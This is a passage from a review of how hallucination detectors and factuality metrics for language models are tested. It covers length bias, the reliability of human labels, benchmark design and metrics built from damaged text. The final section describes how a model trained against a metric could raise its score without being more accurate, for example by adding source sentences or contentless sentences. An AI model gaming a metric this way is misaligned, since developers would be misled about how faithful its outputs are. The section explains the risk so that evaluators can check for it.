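| Semantic entropy | 0.751 | 0.760 | 0.782 | 0.712 |
| EigenScore (internal representations) | 0.763 | 0.686 | 0.817 | 0.656 |
| eRank (internal representations) | 0.765 | 0.638 | 0.765 | 0.611 |

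The scores of all six detectors fell on Mistral, but three rose slightly on Llama. Perplexity had the largest drop, from 0.852 to 0.584 on one dataset. This is a 31% drop, but the paper reports 45.9% because it divides the change by the new score instead of the original. The new score is close to the 0.5 expected from random scoring. Semantic entropy was the most stable detector.

Length explains much of the distortion. Answers longer than 100 tokens nearly always fell below the ROUGE threshold, whether or not they were right. EigenScore's correlation with answer length was 0.83 for Llama and 0.89 for Mistral. A detector that mostly measured length would therefore match the ROUGE labels well. When the researchers repeated the sentences in Mistral's answers four times, without changing any facts, the area under the curve on one dataset rose from 0.852 to 0.964.

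Length also contains some real information, because wrong answers tended to be longer. A new detector is therefore hardly worth its extra computation if it can't beat answer length. In a test where the prompt included five sample answers, the average length of ten answers scored 0.721 for Llama and 0.713 for Mistral against the judge's labels. EigenScore reached 0.747 and 0.694, and semantic entropy 0.773 and 0.732.

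The judge also mislabels some answers. Three people labelled a sample of 200 answers, and by their labels, only 74% of the answers that the judge called hallucinations were wrong, compared with 40% of those that ROUGE did. But the researchers chose the sample to include many cases where the judge and ROUGE disagreed, so both probably do better on ordinary answers. Over the full datasets, ROUGE followed the judge's labels more closely than BLEU, BERTScore and SummaC did, which suggests that some of ROUGE's errors come from using a fixed threshold of 0.3.

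### How reliable the human labels are

Human judgement is the standard for all these comparisons, but researchers often give few details of how they obtained it. Schmidtová, Calò and colleagues (2025), in *Do My Eyes Deceive Me?*, reviewed 64 human evaluations of hallucination published from 2019 to 2024. Five gave no definition of hallucination, and 11 did not make clear what annotators checked the text against. One evaluation defined a score of 0 as "no stuff that is not factual". Only six included examples in their instructions to annotators, and only eight reported all ten details the reviewers looked for.

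Twenty-seven of the evaluations did not report agreement between annotators. Of the rest, 20 reported high agreement, 15 medium and 2 low. Schmidtová and colleagues suggest that researchers may leave out low figures because they expect referees to reject the paper. They ask referees not to reject papers for low agreement if the annotators had proper training and checks, since people can reasonably disagree about whether a text goes beyond its source. Their own review did not measure agreement either. One person annotated each paper, and two of the researchers rechecked everything.

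The labels behind part of the PARENT study show how low agreement can be. To find out which WikiBio references contained only facts that could be inferred from the table, Dhingra and colleagues asked three workers about each one and took the majority view. Fleiss' kappa, which compares observed agreement $P_o$ with the agreement $P_e$ expected by chance, was 0.30:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

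The majority labels marked 62% of the WikiBio references as divergent and 38% as not divergent. If individual answers split the same way, two workers would agree by chance about 53% of the time, and a kappa of 0.30 would mean they actually agreed about 67% of the time. The workers disagreed about what a reader can reasonably infer from a table. The 62% figure is therefore only approximate, as is the evidence that PARENT works equally well at every level of divergence.

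Long documents make annotation harder still. In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026) trained 18 fluent English speakers in two rounds to compare answers with long source texts. A single annotator was still right only about 77% of the time, so a perfect metric would appear about 77% accurate when tested against one such annotator. A majority vote of three on a yes-or-no question would be about 87% accurate if the annotators made their mistakes independently. They probably don't, since a subtle error in a long text is easy for everyone to miss.

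### Seven requirements for a benchmark

Chen and colleagues propose that a benchmark for hallucination detectors should have:

1. hallucinations that models produced naturally, without instructions to make errors
2. test labels that people have verified
3. long source texts
4. training labels with realistic mistakes
5. both intrinsic and extrinsic hallucinations
6. output from several language models
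7. texts from several subject areas

None of the 23 existing benchmarks they examined met all seven, but their own benchmark, TRIVIA+, does. It has 3,224 answers, each with up to six annotations, to questions about source texts of up to 94,000 characters.

The case for testing detectors on natural errors is particularly strong. A 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned to detect hallucinations reached an F1 of 0.996 on HaluEval, whose errors ChatGPT made on request, but only 0.671 on RAGTruth and 0.663 on TRIVIA+, whose errors are natural. A prompted language model without this training scored 0.694 on TRIVIA+. HaluEval's errors evidently have features that a detector can learn without learning to find ordinary hallucinations.

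Human labels matter because models tend to agree with other models. When the researchers replaced the human test labels with a language model's, the F1 of a judge whose prompt included a few examples rose from 0.692 to 0.929. Reporting only the second figure would make the problem look nearly solved. The results also support the requirement for long sources, since the fine-tuned detector's F1 was 0.725 on source texts under 1,000 characters but 0.504 on those over 5,000.

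The fourth requirement is less general because it concerns training detectors rather than scoring them. Corrupting 15% of the training labels lowered the fine-tuned detector's F1 modestly, from 0.663 to between 0.631 and 0.643. The list also omits task variety. TRIVIA+ contains only question answering, so it cannot show how well a detector would work on translations or conversations.

TRIVIA+ also depends on ROUGE, which the researchers used to select questions. To collect more hallucinations, they kept only questions for which one model's answer scored below 0.1 against the reference. This could exclude hallucinations that resemble the right answer, such as a sentence that is correct except for one date. They found that detectors did about equally well at different ROUGE levels within the benchmark, but they couldn't check this for the answers they had already removed.

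### Testing metrics on deliberately damaged text

For most languages and tasks, nobody has collected human labels. *LLM as a Meta-Judge* (Eigler, Libovický and Hurych, March 2026) proposes replacing them with text of known quality. A language model rewrites each reference at one of six levels of damage, from a harmless paraphrase at level 0 to severe hallucination at level 5. A good metric should give lower scores as the damage increases.

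To test the method, they took tasks that already had human ratings and calculated two correlations for each metric, one with the human ratings and one with the damage levels. If $\mathbf{r}_h$ and $\mathbf{r}_s$ are the lists of these correlations for all the metrics, the *meta-correlation* is the Spearman correlation between the two lists:

$$MC = \rho(\mathbf{r}_h, \mathbf{r}_s)$$

A value near 1 means that ranking the metrics using the damaged text gives the same order as ranking them using human judgments. For questions in Czech and Slovak, the best model reached 0.96. Rewording the instructions made little difference. The method costs far less than hiring annotators, so it could help researchers choose a metric for a language with no human ratings.

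Results were less consistent for other tasks. For English summaries, the meta-correlation ranged from 0.04 to 0.83, depending on which model degraded the text and how it was prompted. For English-Czech translation, it never exceeded 0.5. It was high for Czech-Ukrainian translation, but partly because the standard ROUGE software discards Cyrillic letters, which made ROUGE easy to rank last. Someone without human ratings cannot tell whether their task is more like Czech questions or English summaries, and Eigler and colleagues acknowledge that a small set of human labels may still be necessary.

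The study also tested only general metrics that compare an output with a reference, such as BLEU and COMET. There is more reason to doubt that results on artificial errors carry over to natural ones for hallucination detectors. HaluEval shows that requested errors can be much easier to detect, and in translation, Dale and colleagues found that ALTI+ beat log-probability on induced hallucinations but lost to it on natural ones. Tests on damaged text are useful for eliminating metrics that miss even obvious errors, but passing them is weak evidence that a metric will find the errors a real system makes.

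### When a metric becomes a training target

Developers also use metrics to improve systems, by filtering training data, choosing between model versions or rewarding a model for outputs that score well. This changes what the metric can measure. Suppose 30% of a model's outputs contain a hallucination, and a metric catches 80% of these while wrongly flagging 10% of the faithful outputs. If training removes everything the metric would flag and leaves the rest in the same proportions, the remaining hallucination rate is

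$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.2}{0.3 \times 0.2 + 0.7 \times 0.9} \approx 0.087$$

The model's hallucination rate has fallen from 30% to about 9%, but the metric now gives a rate of zero because it misses all the remaining errors. The metric's original 80% detection rate therefore no longer applies.

The result can be worse if the model finds an easier way to raise its score than being accurate. Ramprasad and Wallace (2024), in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, found several such ways by editing finished summaries. Adding a random sentence from the source to an unfaithful summary often raised its score as much as correcting the error did. Adding a sentence with no content also raised the scores from entailment metrics and trained classifiers, often by more than the score difference between less and more factual models.

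A GPT-4o mini judge was much harder to fool in this way, but it relied partly on its own knowledge. When the source contradicted well-known facts, the judge scored an unsupported but true summary above a supported one in 3.1% of cases. When the source was accurate, it made comparable errors in 0.2% of cases. A model trained to score well with this judge might learn to correct its sources when it should report what they contain.

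Ramprasad and Wallace did not train a model on any of these scores, so their results show that shortcuts exist but not how easily a model would learn them in training. The risk is greatest for metrics that agree poorly with people on individual texts, because training rewards individual texts. Dhingra and colleagues raise this concern about their own field, citing an earlier argument that improving such a score is meaningless. PARENT agreed with the human choice in only about 60% of pairs.

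Testing the trained system with a different metric helps only if the two metrics have different weaknesses, and many metrics are biased toward copied text. Godbole and Jia therefore recommend that anyone who claims to have reduced hallucination check the metric's decisions by hand on outputs from both the old and new systems. Checking only the old system's outputs would miss any new kinds of error that training introduced.
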